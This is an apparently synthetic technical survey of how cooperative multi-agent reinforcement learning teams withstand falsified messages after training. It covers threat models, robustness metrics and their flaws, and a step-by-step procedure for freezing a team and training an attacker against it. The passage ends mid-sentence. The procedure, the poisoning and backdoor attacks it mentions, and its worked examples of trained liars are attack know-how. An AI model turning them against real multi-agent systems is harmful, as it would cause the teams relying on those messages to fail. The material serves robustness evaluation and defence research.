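# Zero-shot robustness of cooperating reinforcement learning agents to adversarial communication, and how it is measured

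## Cooperative agents that exchange messages, and attacks after training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a neural network that steers a robot or a game character, learns a task by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward for its actions and, over many attempts, shifts towards actions that earn more. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) puts several learning agents into one environment, and in the cooperative kind they all receive the same reward. Such teams often do better when the agents can send one another messages, but they then come to rely on those messages. An attacker who can falsify some of the messages after training can use that reliance to make the team fail. Zero-shot robustness is how much of its performance the team keeps under such an attack when it has not encountered that attack in training.

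### The team and its messages

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode (one complete run of the task), usually with later rewards counting for less. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) write the return from step t as Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps after t adds 7.29 to the return.

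*IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a hunting game in which several predators on a grid have to catch a prey together. Each predator sees only the squares around it, and a predator that attacks alone may die.

The usual model for such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩, whose parts are easy to read off the hunt:

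- I is the set of agents, here N predators.
- S is the set of states. A state is the full truth about the game, such as the position of every predator and of the prey, and no agent sees all of it.
- Aᵢ holds the actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes a joint action a.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
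- Oᵢ holds the observations agent i can receive, and the function O gives the probability of each joint observation once the agents have acted and the state has changed.
- H is the number of steps in an episode and γ the discount factor. Most work needs only one of the two.

Each agent i keeps a history hᵢ of its own actions and observations. Its local policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action given only that history. The team's joint policy is therefore a product, π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × π_N(a_N | h_N). This limits the team, because the first predator cannot base its move on what the second one sees.

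Messages let an agent act on more than its own history. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) uses the Dec-POMDP-Com, which adds a set M of possible messages and gives every agent two policies. Both take the agent's history and incoming messages as inputs, but the message policy produces an outgoing message and the action policy produces an action. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) divides the agent the same way. In its set-up, every agent sends a message to every other agent at each step, so each agent acts on its history and the N−1 messages it receives. The division matters because an attacker can take over an agent's messages without changing its actions. For example, a predator agent can keep hunting normally while the attacker sends false reports in its name.

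In a fixed protocol, a designer decides in advance what the messages contain, for example each agent's coordinates or everything it sees. Amato recalls a 2002 result of Pynadath and Tambe that supports full sharing: if messages are instant, free and noiseless, no scheme does better than having every agent share its observations at every step. Real channels often lack the bandwidth for this, as *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) points out, which is one reason to let agents learn more compact messages. An attacker who can reach the channel also breaks the noiseless condition, so the result no longer justifies sharing everything or believing every message.

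With a learned protocol, the agents work out for themselves what to send. Foerster and colleagues tried two methods. In Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), an agent learns to choose messages the same way it learns to choose actions, from reward alone. Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL) also passes the receiver's error signal back through the channel during training, so the sender learns directly how its message should have differed. Wittner (2026) notes in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that people often cannot interpret the resulting codes. Presumably they cannot spot a false message in such a code by eye either. Mao and colleagues use a partly learned protocol, in which the rules by which predators agree on a joint attack are fixed but the agents learn when to propose one.

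### What the attacker can do

A threat model lists what an attacker can do and what it knows. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put the stress on knowledge, and observe that attacks which need less of it apply more widely but are harder to design and usually do less damage. A robustness figure without its threat model says very little, since published attackers differ a good deal:

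| Work | What the attacker falsifies | How much of it | Size of each change | Knowledge of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Messages on their way to an agent | Up to C of N−1 at every step, with C below (N−1)/2 | Arbitrary | Left open |
| Xue and colleagues | Messages from agents it has taken over | A set number of agents, which do not coordinate | A penalty discourages large changes | Black-box |
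| Standen and colleagues | Messages that reach a single victim | k messages, at chosen steps | Bounded distance from the original | White-box |
| Mao and colleagues | The channels of t agents | All messages from those agents | Arbitrary | Not spelled out; the attacker trains against the team |

Corrupting a channel and corrupting an agent look the same to the receiver, who gets a false message under a familiar name, but they require different defenses. Encryption may secure a channel, but Sun and colleagues point out that it does not stop a hacked device from altering messages before sending them. A hijacked agent could also do harm through its actions. Xue and colleagues exclude this possibility by having corrupted agents keep their old action policy to avoid notice. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023)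 studies the reverse case, in which one hijacked agent sends no messages and misleads the others through its behavior. A team's score against that attacker is weak evidence of how it would cope with false messages. Standen and colleagues also distinguish between altering messages that agents sent and injecting new ones.

The attack budget, C, is the number of false messages. Under Sun and colleagues' limit, each agent in a team of nine receives eight messages, of which at most three can be false at any step. They argue that this is realistic because tampering with each channel takes effort and tampering with most of them would draw attention. The limit also suits defences that rely on a vote, since it keeps false messages in the minority. The budget is more informative as a share of messages than as a count, because Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*,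 found that an attack did less damage as the number of honest agents grew.

Attacks also differ in how much they may change a message. Tu and colleagues keep their changes too small to notice, following work on images, where an attacker shifts each pixel slightly. Sun and colleagues object that many stealthy attacks are not small in this sense. Swapping one word in a sentence, for example, may produce a large numerical distance while the sentence still looks ordinary. The size limit can decide the outcome. Suppose a victim heads for the average of five reported positions, and all five honest reports are 10. An attacker who may shift one report by at most 1 can move the average to 10.2. An attacker without this limit can report 60 and move it to 20. A team that withstands arbitrary changes to C messages also withstands small changes to that many messages, but the reverse does not follow.

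Standen and colleagues distinguish attacks on a single victim from broadcast attacks, in which all the agents receive the altered message. An attacker that can send different messages to different receivers could, in the hunting game, tell some predators that help is coming and others that it is not, so that only half the team charges. Standen and colleagues also let the attacker choose the steps at which it interferes, reasoning that rarer interference is harder to detect.

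An attacker is usually called white-box if it knows the team's models fully, grey-box if it knows them partly and black-box if it doesn't know them at all. Papers use these labels inconsistently. Xue and colleagues call their attacker black-box, yet it learns from the team's reward. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) calls a learned attacker white-box because it knows the victim's reward. On these descriptions, the two attackers have much the same information. It is safer to ask what the attacker can actually obtain, as Andam and colleagues do. They rank assumptions from least to most plausible, starting with access to the policy's weights, then pairs of observations and actions, then observations alone, and finally an attacker that can read nothing and only inject disturbances.

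Standen and colleagues distinguish the success of an attack, meaning that the victim changed its action, from its impact on the team's performance. An attack can succeed without hurting performance, because a well-trained agent often has several good actions, and switching between them does the team no harm. Robustness here concerns impact. Sun and colleagues also include accidents, such as broken sensors and failed links, in their threat model, arguing that these are no worse than what a deliberate attacker would do.

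### Why the attack comes after training

During the training phase, a team's policies change from episode to episode. During the testing phase, the policies are fixed and attackers act. Sun and colleagues treat the training phase as a safe place, typically a simulator with honest messages, and the testing phase as the real world. A simulator suits the most common training arrangement, which Amato calls centralised training for decentralised execution. In this arrangement, the learning algorithm can use any information available during training, including the true state and the other agents' policies, which a simulator can easily supply.

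When messages during training are honest, a predator that ignores a report about the prey loses reward, so it learns to act on reports. Foerster and colleagues explain that a useful message earns its sender a reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it, and that otherwise the sender learns to stop sending it. Senders therefore learn to send informative messages as receivers learn to act on them. No training episode rewards a receiver for checking a report against its own observations.

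Because the agents' policies take in a history, a frozen policy could in principle detect that one teammate's reports keep turning out wrong and discount the next one. But training reinforces habits that raise the return, and this one never does when the senders are honest. Foerster and colleagues add random noise to the channel during DIAL's training and found it essential for good results. Such noise is only a partial substitute for lying senders, because it is not chosen to arrive at the worst moment or to convey the most damaging falsehood.

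Freezing the victims' policies also makes the attacker's job much easier. Learning alongside other learners is hard because the environment seems to shift as they change. Li and colleagues observe that when the victims' policies stay fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The team is then part of the attacker's environment, and the attacker trains against it until it finds a weakness. This training doesn't require access to the real team, since Li and colleagues trained their adversary in simulation, froze it, and then deployed it against physical robots.

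Poisoning attacks, by contrast, interfere while the team is still learning. Andam and colleagues describe poisoning attacks that tamper with rewards, the environment, observations or actions so that the agents learn a policy of the attacker's choosing. A related attack plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour later. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2022) uses such a backdoor to take full control of the victim. To poison a team, the attacker must be present during training, which Andam and colleagues note is not always feasible. The names of the phases refer to the team's learning, not the attacker's, so an attacker that spends weeks training against a finished team is still carrying out a testing-phase attack.

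### What "zero-shot" means

The "zero" counts the team's encounters with the attack. It places no limit on the attacker's encounters with the team, which may run to as many episodes as the attacker can afford. Mao and colleagues use the term in this way: they train attackers in the testing phase to do as much harm as possible, and report the fraction of its attacker-free performance that the team retains. They add that this displays robustness "against any attack scheme", which is more than such a test can establish, since a trained attacker is one attack and training may have missed a better one. (Amato also mentions zero-shot coordination, a separate problem in which agents have to work with unfamiliar partners who are not trying to harm them.)

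Teams that face an unfamiliar attacker can have very different pasts, and it helps to sort them by what they met in training.

The strictest test uses a team that has only ever received honest messages. Sun and colleagues train their agents without attackers. Each agent learns to act on a random subset of its messages. During testing, it computes an action for every subset of that size and takes the majority choice or the median. The protocol of Mao and colleagues also does not depend on having seen an attack. Although neither team has experienced the attacker's scheme, both designs rely on a rough idea of how many attackers to expect. Mao and colleagues set one of the protocol's thresholds according to the number of attackers, and Sun and colleagues assume that honest messages outnumber false ones.

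Other teams have trained agents against attackers of a different kind from those in the test. One example is Mao and colleagues' test of ADMAC, a defence in which agents estimate how reliable each message is. They report that its estimator had learned from specific types of attack, and they tested it against attackers that could send any message. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* likewise trains policies adversarially, then measures how often they complete the task under a learned attacker and under random messages. Good results in such a test show that robustness learned against one attack carries over to another. Bad results are harder to interpret, because the defence itself may be weak or its training may have been too narrow.

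The mildest case is a team that trained against one kind of attacker and then meets a new attacker of the same kind, retrained against the team in its current form. Whether this counts as zero-shot is debatable, since only the particular attacker is new. It is still a real test, because a team can learn the habits of the attackers it trained with rather than how to handle false messages in general. Xue and colleagues, who built a filter that learns to detect and repair malicious messages, warn that its effectiveness can drop quickly if attackers know about it and adjust. Mao and colleagues compare a team that went through repeated rounds of training with attackers against ADMAC and against teams that had never met an attacker. The scores are in the same unit, but the teams differed in how prepared they were for an attack.

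## The robustness ratio: definition, worked example and limits

Mao and colleagues report scores as fractions of attacker-free performance. They call this fraction the robustness percentage and define it as "the ratio of performance with attackers (during the testing phase)" to performance without attackers during the training phase. The definition doesn't specify whether performance means a return or a win rate, and the two can give very different ratios for the same team. It also takes the attacker-free score from the training phase, when Q-learning agents like these usually still take some random actions to explore. If those actions lower the attacker-free score, they raise the ratio. It is safer to freeze the team first and then run it with and without attackers, so that the attack is the only difference. The short version of the paper, published at a 2025 conference, gives the same percentages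 without that definition. Neither version's table includes the underlying scores with and without attackers, so a ratio of 100% could belong to a team that nearly always succeeds or to one that seldom does.

### The ratio in symbols

Let J(π) be the expected return of a frozen team π without attackers, and J(π, ν) its expected return when attacker ν interferes. The robustness ratio is

ρ(π, ν) = J(π, ν) / J(π).

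Win rates can replace returns throughout. The ratio is 1 if the attacker has no effect and 0.5 if it halves the team's performance.

This ratio describes a team facing one particular attacker. For the worst case, let N(C) be the set of all attackers that corrupt at most C messages at each step. Then

ρ_C(π) = min J(π, ν) / J(π), taken over every ν in N(C).

Testers cannot try every attacker in N(C), so they train one or a few from the set. The worst-case ratio is the minimum over the whole set, so if J(π) is positive, the ratio measured with any one of these attackers is an upper bound on it. Suppose the first attacker cuts a team's win rate from 0.90 to 0.63. The ratio is 0.70, so the worst-case ratio is at most 0.70. If a second attacker cuts the win rate to 0.45, the bound falls to 0.50, and no later attacker can raise it. A lower bound requires a proof that covers every attacker in the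 set.

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as the expected return averaged over a distribution of disturbances, rather than the return under the worst one, and doesn't divide it by clean performance. This average can stay high even if one rare pattern of false messages would ruin the team's performance, and a trained attacker searches for such patterns.

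### Three imaginary teams

The following figures are invented for illustration. Teams A and B use messages. Team C ignores them, so false messages cannot affect it.

| Team | Clean win rate | Attacked win rate | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Team A has the best clean performance, team B the best attacked performance and team C the best ratio. Which team to deploy depends on how often attackers are present. If they are present in a share p of episodes, team A wins 0.90 − 0.45p of its episodes on average and team B wins 0.60 − 0.06p. Team A is therefore the better choice unless attackers are present in more than about 77% of episodes. Team C is never the best choice, despite its perfect ratio, because team B wins more often even when every episode is under attack.

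### Where the ratio misleads

Team C's score is an extreme case of a general problem with the ratio, which compares a team only with itself. A team that wins 2% of its episodes with or without attackers also has a ratio of 1. A defence could therefore raise the ratio simply by teaching agents to rely less on the messages they receive, but they would also lose some of the benefit of communication.

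An improvement can also lower the ratio. If team B's clean win rate rose from 0.60 to 0.90 and its attacked win rate from 0.54 to 0.70, the ratio would drop from 0.90 to 0.78, although the team would be better in both conditions. Something like this seems to have happened when Li and colleagues tuned the training settings of their teams. Average performance rose by 52.60% without disturbances and by 34.78% with them, both relative to the gain that the default settings had achieved over an untrained model. These averages suggest that the fraction of the gain that remained under disturbances fell by about 12%, though this figure is rough because averages over many tasks don't divide exactly.

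Negative returns cause a more serious problem. A team with a return of −50 without an attack and −100 under attack has a ratio of 2, which wrongly suggests that the attack doubled its performance. Adding 200 points to every episode, whatever the agents do, changes the returns to 150 and 100 and the ratio to 0.67. This bonus does not affect which policy is best, so two laboratories could report 2 and 0.67 for identical behaviour. A large enough bonus brings the ratio arbitrarily close to 1. The bound on the worst case also reverses when the clean return is negative, because more harmful attackers then produce larger ratios.

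Standen and colleagues provide a real example in Traffic Junction, a simulation in which cars cross intersections and must avoid colliding. The reward consists entirely of penalties of 10 points per collision and 0.01 points for each step a car spends in the system. In the larger version of the task, with up to 20 cars, one attack lowered the return from −28.2 to −261.1, a ratio of 9.3. Collisions per episode rose from 0.14 to 22.0, a factor of about 157. The collision factor is much larger because time penalties account for nearly all of the clean return. Neither factor can be read as a percentage of performance retained.

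Even a positive clean score makes the ratio erratic if it is small. In another test by Standen and colleagues, three agents that had learned to communicate by RIAL had to find a location on a grid and gather there. Their clean reward was 0.68 per episode. One attack raised the reward to 1.38 when it struck at about a quarter of the steps and cut it to 0.03 when it struck at about three quarters, for ratios of 2.03 and 0.04. The number of agents at the goal when the episode ended was 1.85 without an attack, 2.43 under the less frequent attack and 1.56 under the more frequent one, for ratios of 1.31 and 0.84. The more frequent attack therefore reduced performance by 96% when measured by reward, but by 16% when measured by agents at the goal. Much of this gap arises because the reward in this game is slightly negative when no agent has reached the goal, so a total near zero does not mean that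 the team achieved nothing.

Win rates avoid the problem with the zero, since a win rate of 0 means the team never wins, but they can still be small.

The navigation test also produced ratios above 1, which should be impossible for a well-trained team because false messages could only make it act worse. Standen and colleagues attribute the gains to local optima, meaning that training had settled on a policy that small changes could not improve, although better policies existed. They concede that this undermines their assumption that the teams were well trained. A ratio above 1 therefore suggests a fault in the clean team, or chance, and should not count in a defence's favour.

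### Other ways to score the same episodes

The absolute drop, J(π) − J(π, ν), is the most obvious alternative. In the example with negative returns, it is 50 both before and after the 200-point bonus, so it doesn't depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. But drops from different tasks are hard to compare because the drop depends on the units, and multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies it by ten. It also favours teams with little reward to lose: team C has a drop of 0, team B 0.06 and team A 0.45. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) uses the drop in reward and in win rate to compare attacks. The drop suits that purpose because every attack targets the same team, so the clean score is always the same.

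Percentages make tasks with different scales comparable. *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues for reporting the percentage change from the unattacked reward alongside the raw scores when policies start from different baselines. For positive scores, this change is the robustness ratio minus 1, so team A's is −50%. The paper also gives scores for an earlier defence on several Atari games, where the attacker makes tiny changes to what a single agent sees. Scores without an attack range from about 20 in Pong to about 12,000 in Road Runner. Dividing the scores under attack by the scores without one shows that the defence kept over 99% of its score in Pong, 48% in Road Runner and 8% in Bank Heist. Judged by the raw drops, which were 0.06, about 6,353 and about 221 points respectively, the defence would appear to do worst in Road Runner instead of Bank Heist.

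*WMAttack* (2026), which searches for attacks on agents that learn a model of their environment, divides the drop by |J(π)| + 1. The absolute value handles negative returns, and the added 1 prevents division by zero. For the returns of −50 and −100, this gives 50/51 ≈ 0.98, which has the right sign. But after the 200-point bonus it gives 50/151 ≈ 0.33, so the result still depends on where the scale's zero is set. The added 1 is negligible beside a return of 150 but at least as large as any win rate, so Team A's loss of half its wins comes out as 0.45/1.90 ≈ 0.24.

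Attacked performance alone is the relevant measure for a user under constant attack, and a team cannot improve its score by performing poorly without attack. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares defences by their average win rate under attack over five training runs with different random seeds. However, this measure mixes robustness with general skill, so a strong team that loses half its wins under attack can outscore a mediocre team that loses none.

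Reporting clean and attacked win rates side by side lets readers compute whichever measure they prefer. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* does this for its defence, DMAC. In StarCraft, a video game in which each agent controls one unit, a team using a communication method called T2MAC won 81.2% of its episodes without attackers and 27.8% against a trained attacker, a ratio of 0.34. After DMAC's adversarial training, the win rates were 83.7% and 60.4%, a ratio of 0.72. The paper's headline claim is that DMAC improves T2MAC's robustness by up to 81.9% compared with rival defences. That number matches the attacked win rate of 60.4% divided by a rival defence's 33.2%, minus 1. It is a relative gain in attacked performance, not a robustness percentage in the sense of Mao and colleagues.

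Standen and colleagues also report each attack's success rate, the share of attacked steps at which the victim changed its action. In the larger Traffic Junction, this rate had little relation to the attack's impact. One attack changed the victim's action at every attacked step but lowered the return only from −28.2 to between −29.1 and −29.4. The attack that caused 22 collisions changed the action at 96% of attacked steps.

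None of these measures isolates what communication contributes. For that, the no-communication baseline J₀ is needed, which is the performance of agents trained to act without messages. The share of the communication gain that survives an attack is

g = (J(π, ν) − J₀) / (J(π) − J₀).

Here g = 1 means that the attack cost the team nothing, g = 0 that the team would have done equally well without a channel, and a negative g that the messages did more harm than good. Adding a constant to every return cancels out, and so does a change of units. If team C serves as the baseline, J₀ is 0.50 and the four measures come out as follows:

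| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Attacked win rate | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Robustness ratio | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Share of communication gain kept | −0.125 | 0.4 | undefined |

Team A lost all the benefit of communication and slightly more, as its share of −0.125 shows, although its ratio of 0.50 suggests a loss of only half. Team C gained nothing from communication, so its share is undefined (0/0), which is more sensible than a perfect score.

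Related measures use other baselines. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) scales each return so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy from standard training scores 1, which lets it average over tasks. Li and colleagues use an untrained model as the zero when they compare training settings. These baselines show how much of the benefit of training remains, rather than the benefit of communication, as J₀ does. The plain robustness ratio is the special case with a baseline of zero. The 2025 scale can fall below 0 under attack, because a misled policy can do worse than a random one, although the scale is supposed to stay between 0 and 1.

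Computing the share requires training an extra team as a baseline, and training it well. A badly trained baseline lowers J₀, which makes communication look more valuable than it is and the share of that value lost look smaller.

All these measures describe a single attack budget. Two recent benchmarks from outside the multi-agent setting test several budgets and compute the area under the curve of return against budget. *RoAd-RL* (2026) divides this area by clean performance, so a team or agent that loses no performance under attack scores 1. Applied to messages, this method would distinguish between teams that have the same ratio at the largest budget. For example, two teams might both have a win rate of 0.90 without attack and 0.45 with three false messages per step. The first team's win rate is 0.85 with one false message and 0.60 with two, while the second's falls to 0.45 at the first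 false message. Joining the points with straight lines, averaging over the range and dividing by the clean win rate gives 0.79 for the first team and 0.58 for the second.

*ARB4WM* (2026) instead divides the area by a constant, 1,000 for one set of control tasks and 1 for success rates, on the grounds that models differ in clean performance. Its score therefore behaves like an average of performance under attack, and a weak model cannot score well just because attacks barely lower its already poor performance. Both benchmarks use the term "normalised area under the curve", so readers have to check the denominator before comparing scores.

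### How precise a measured ratio is

Win rates come from a limited number of episodes, and the ratio inherits the error of both. If each condition has n independent episodes, with win rates p_c clean and p_a attacked, the standard error of the ratio is approximately

ρ × √[(1 − p_a)/(n p_a) + (1 − p_c)/(n p_c)].

For team A with 100 episodes per condition, the standard error is 0.50 × √(0.0122 + 0.0011) ≈ 0.058. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from roughly 0.39 to 0.61. More than 90% of the variance comes from the attacked episodes, so a tester who can run more episodes should add attacked ones. Narrowing the interval to 0.45–0.55 takes a little over 500 episodes per condition.

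The same calculation gives team B an interval of 0.68 to 1.12 and team C one of 0.72 to 1.28. A hundred episodes are enough to tell team A from the other two but nowhere near enough to rank B against C. Low win rates are much worse. A team that wins 10 of 100 clean episodes and 5 of 100 attacked ones also has a ratio of 0.50, but its interval runs from about −0.02 to 1.02. (At such low counts the approximation is itself poor, as the impossible negative value shows.)

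The share of the communication gain is harder still to estimate precisely, because its denominator is the difference between two measured win rates. Team B's gain over the baseline is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.07 at 100 episodes each. The data would be compatible with no gain at all, in which case the share of 0.4 would be meaningless. Reporting this measure for a team with a modest gain requires thousands of episodes.

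These intervals assume one frozen team and one fixed attacker. Retraining either can change the result by more than chance variation between episodes does, and running more episodes with the same pair does not measure this effect. Judging a training method, rather than one team it produced, requires several independently trained teams, each with its own attacker. Li and colleagues, for instance, use five seeds for every setting, and *RoAd-RL* uses three seeds with 40 episodes per seed at each budget. Even when the interval is very narrow, the main error is still that the measured ratio is too high, since a better attacker than the one tested would lower it.

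### Robustness and resilience

The ratio describes performance while an attacker is active. A separate question is whether the team recovers once the attacker has gone, and Li and colleagues complain that research on MARL often uses "robustness" and "resilience" interchangeably for the two. In their definition, resilience is the expected return of an episode that starts in the state where a disturbance left the team and then continues without any disturbance:

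- Robustness: the average over disturbances u of E[Σ γᵗrₜ], with u acting on the team from an ordinary starting state.
- Resilience: the average over disturbances u of E[Σ γᵗrₜ], starting from the disturbed state s_u, with u switched off.

In the hunting game, robustness would be how much the predators catch while receiving false reports. Resilience would be how much they catch once the reports are true again, starting from the positions they reached by following the false ones.

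Two cases with simulated quadrotors (small drones with four rotors) show that the properties can come apart. In the first, slight noise in what the drones observed let them get near their goals but kept them from holding position. Once the noise stopped, they flew to their goals normally, so they were resilient without being robust. In the second, the drones coped with more and larger obstacles, apart from minor collisions. But when they started from the state in which that disturbance had left them, close to the goal, one accelerated too hard and overshot, and both then struggled to settle. Li and colleagues explain that the drones had rarely started so near a goal in training. (The headings over these two cases in their appendix appear to have changed places.)

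As the second case suggests, resilience scores are difficult to compare because the starting state s_u depends on how the team behaved during the disturbance. Two teams therefore usually begin recovering from different states. A team that held up well may start with most of the task done and little reward left to collect. To compare recovery alone, a tester would have to put both teams in the same disturbed states.

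The study ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks, including robot hands, traffic control and power grids, with 13 kinds of disturbance. Teams that did well without disturbances also tended to be robust and resilient under mild ones, but this relation weakened as the disturbances grew more severe, so performance without disturbances is a poor guide to performance under a strong attack. Robustness to one kind of disturbance also did not carry over well to another. A team's score under disturbed observations was a poor predictor of its score under disturbed actions, and teams that coped with a small disturbance to all agents did not necessarily cope with a large one to a single agent. It is plausible that robustness to false messages also has to be tested separately, but this is an extrapolation, because none of the 13 disturbances falsified messages.

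## Experiments that freeze a team and train an attacker against it

A direct way to test a team against false messages is to freeze it after training and then train an attacker to make it fail. Blumenkamp and Prorok used a version of this design early on in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and Xue and colleagues soon followed. One of the few earlier studies, *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), combined a learned adversarial policy with computed perturbations in StarCraft II. Researchers still use the design, for instance in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*.

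### The procedure

1. Train the team with honest messages until its return stops improving.
2. Freeze every policy in the team. This includes the message policies of the honest agents, which could otherwise adjust to the attack.
3. Run the frozen team without an attacker and record its clean performance.
4. Decide what the attacker observes and what it may send. The attacker of Xue and colleagues sees the hijacked agent's history, its incoming messages and the message m it was about to send. It produces a vector δ and sends either m + δ or the blend (1 − ω)m + ωδ.
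5. Reward the attacker at each step with the negative of the team's reward, so that raising its own return lowers the team's. If the target is a single victim with its own reward, use the negative of that instead.
6. Train the attacker with a standard algorithm. A common choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how far the policy moves in one update.
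7. Freeze the attacker too, and measure the team's performance on fresh episodes.

Testers measure the attacker on fresh episodes after training because the exploratory actions it takes during training usually make it look weaker than it is. If they train several attackers and keep the most harmful, they also need episodes that they didn't use to pick it. Otherwise they may overstate the harm it does, since part of its lead may be luck.

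Freezing the team is also fairly realistic. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, note that engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, because retraining could introduce new faults. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *SUB-PLAY*, add that a manufacturer's drones or legged robots may run the same policies for months or years between updates. An attacker who finds a weakness during that time can use it against every customer.

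### The attacker's learning problem

Freezing a team makes it part of the attacker's environment, so training the attacker becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Gleave and colleagues formalize this for two-player games, and the same approach works when the attacker acts by sending messages.

Let s be the state, h the team's joint history and m the attacker's messages. The team chooses joint action a with probability π(a | h, m), and the environment then moves to s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). Summing over the team's possible actions merges these two steps:

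P(s′ | s, h, m) = Σₐ π(a | h, m) T(s, a, s′).

The attacker's expected reward for sending message m in state s, after history h, is −Σₐ π(a | h, m) R(s, a). Because the team's policies π are frozen, neither this reward nor the transition probabilities T change while the attacker learns. The attacker's problem is therefore a Markov decision process, the standard problem for a single learner, with messages as its actions. The state has to include h because the team's policies may remember earlier messages. An attacker usually sees only part of s and h, which makes the problem harder, but it is still a single-learner problem. The attacker doesn't need to know π or T, since it can send messages and observe what happens.

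The amount of training an attacker needs varies a lot. Gleave and colleagues trained attackers for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the at least 680 million steps used to train the simulated robots they attacked. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained the attacker for longer than the team in all three of their tasks. In one, the attacker trained for 15 million steps and the team for 2 million. A tester who gives the attacker a small fraction of the team's training may therefore stop too early.

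### One messenger, then three

A small invented example shows what such an attacker learns. An agent must go left or right, and each is correct half the time. Only a messenger can see which is correct, and the agent has learned to follow the messenger's directions. An attacker takes over the messenger and receives a reward of −1 when the agent chooses correctly and 0 otherwise.

At first the attacker sends "left" and "right" at random, and the agent succeeds half the time. When the correct direction is left, sending "left" earns −1 and sending "right" earns 0, so the attacker learns to send "right". It learns the reverse when the correct direction is right. After training, it always sends the wrong direction, so the agent always fails. If the attacker couldn't see the correct direction, no message policy could push the success rate below 0.5.

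Now let the agent follow the majority of three messengers:

| Messages | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One messenger, honest | 1.0 |
| One messenger, random | 0.5 |
| One messenger, trained liar that sees the truth | 0 |
| Three messengers, one trained liar | 1.0 |
| Three messengers, two random | 0.75 |
| Three messengers, two trained liars | 0 |

The clean success rate is 1.0 throughout, so these figures are also robustness ratios. The single-messenger agent would have a ratio of 0.5 in a random-message test, although its worst-case ratio is 0.

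A trained attacker that succeeds proves that the team has a weakness, because anyone can run the attacker again and watch the team fail. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the team is robust. Suppose a team follows the majority of three messengers, one of which lies. The attacker receives −1 whatever it sends, so its learning curve stays flat, but a bug or a badly chosen learning rate would produce the same curve. Here we can tell without an experiment that the team is robust to one liar, because the two honest votes outnumber the false one. There is usually no such argument for a team of neural networks, so a flat curve could mean either that the team is robust or that the attacker is weak.

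Testers can rule out the crudest errors by running the same attacker on a team with a known weakness, such as the single-messenger agent, but the attacker could still miss a subtler flaw. Blumenkamp and Prorok prove that their own attacker converges, but only to a local maximum of its return, so the same attacker with different settings might do more harm. Adversarial tests also don't address cases where agents fail to cooperate without any interference, as Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) point out in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

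### Several attackers

If one controller chooses all the false messages, the attacker still has a single-learner problem, just with more possible actions. If each corrupted agent has its own policy and its own view, the attackers are themselves a cooperative team of learners, and each one's surroundings shift as the others learn. Ma and colleagues make this distinction formally for games between two teams. Fixing the victims' joint policy removes the victims as players, but the attackers still have to learn to work together from partial observations. (Their attackers harm the victims through physical actions rather than messages.)

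Suppose two of the three messengers in the vote are corrupted and both start out honest, except that each tries a lie in 5% of episodes. A lie from one attacker has no effect unless the other also lies, so it lowers the success rate only from 1.0 to 0.95. Each attacker therefore gains little by lying, even though together they could reduce the success rate to 0. If both had started with random messages, a lie from either would have lowered the success rate from 1.0 to 0.5, a much clearer signal. A single controller can also credit the gain to the pair of lies. When separately trained attackers fail, this is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than when a single controller with the same budget fails.

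Xue and colleagues train each attacker with the single-attacker method, and the attackers do not coordinate, so that they stay hidden. An attacker that coordinates its false messages in advance could do more damage.

### A selfish agent in a cooperative team

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a team to maximise the sum of its members' rewards, then replaced one member with an agent that maximised only its own. The team's policies stayed fixed while the newcomer learned how to move and what to send. They tried this in three grid worlds:

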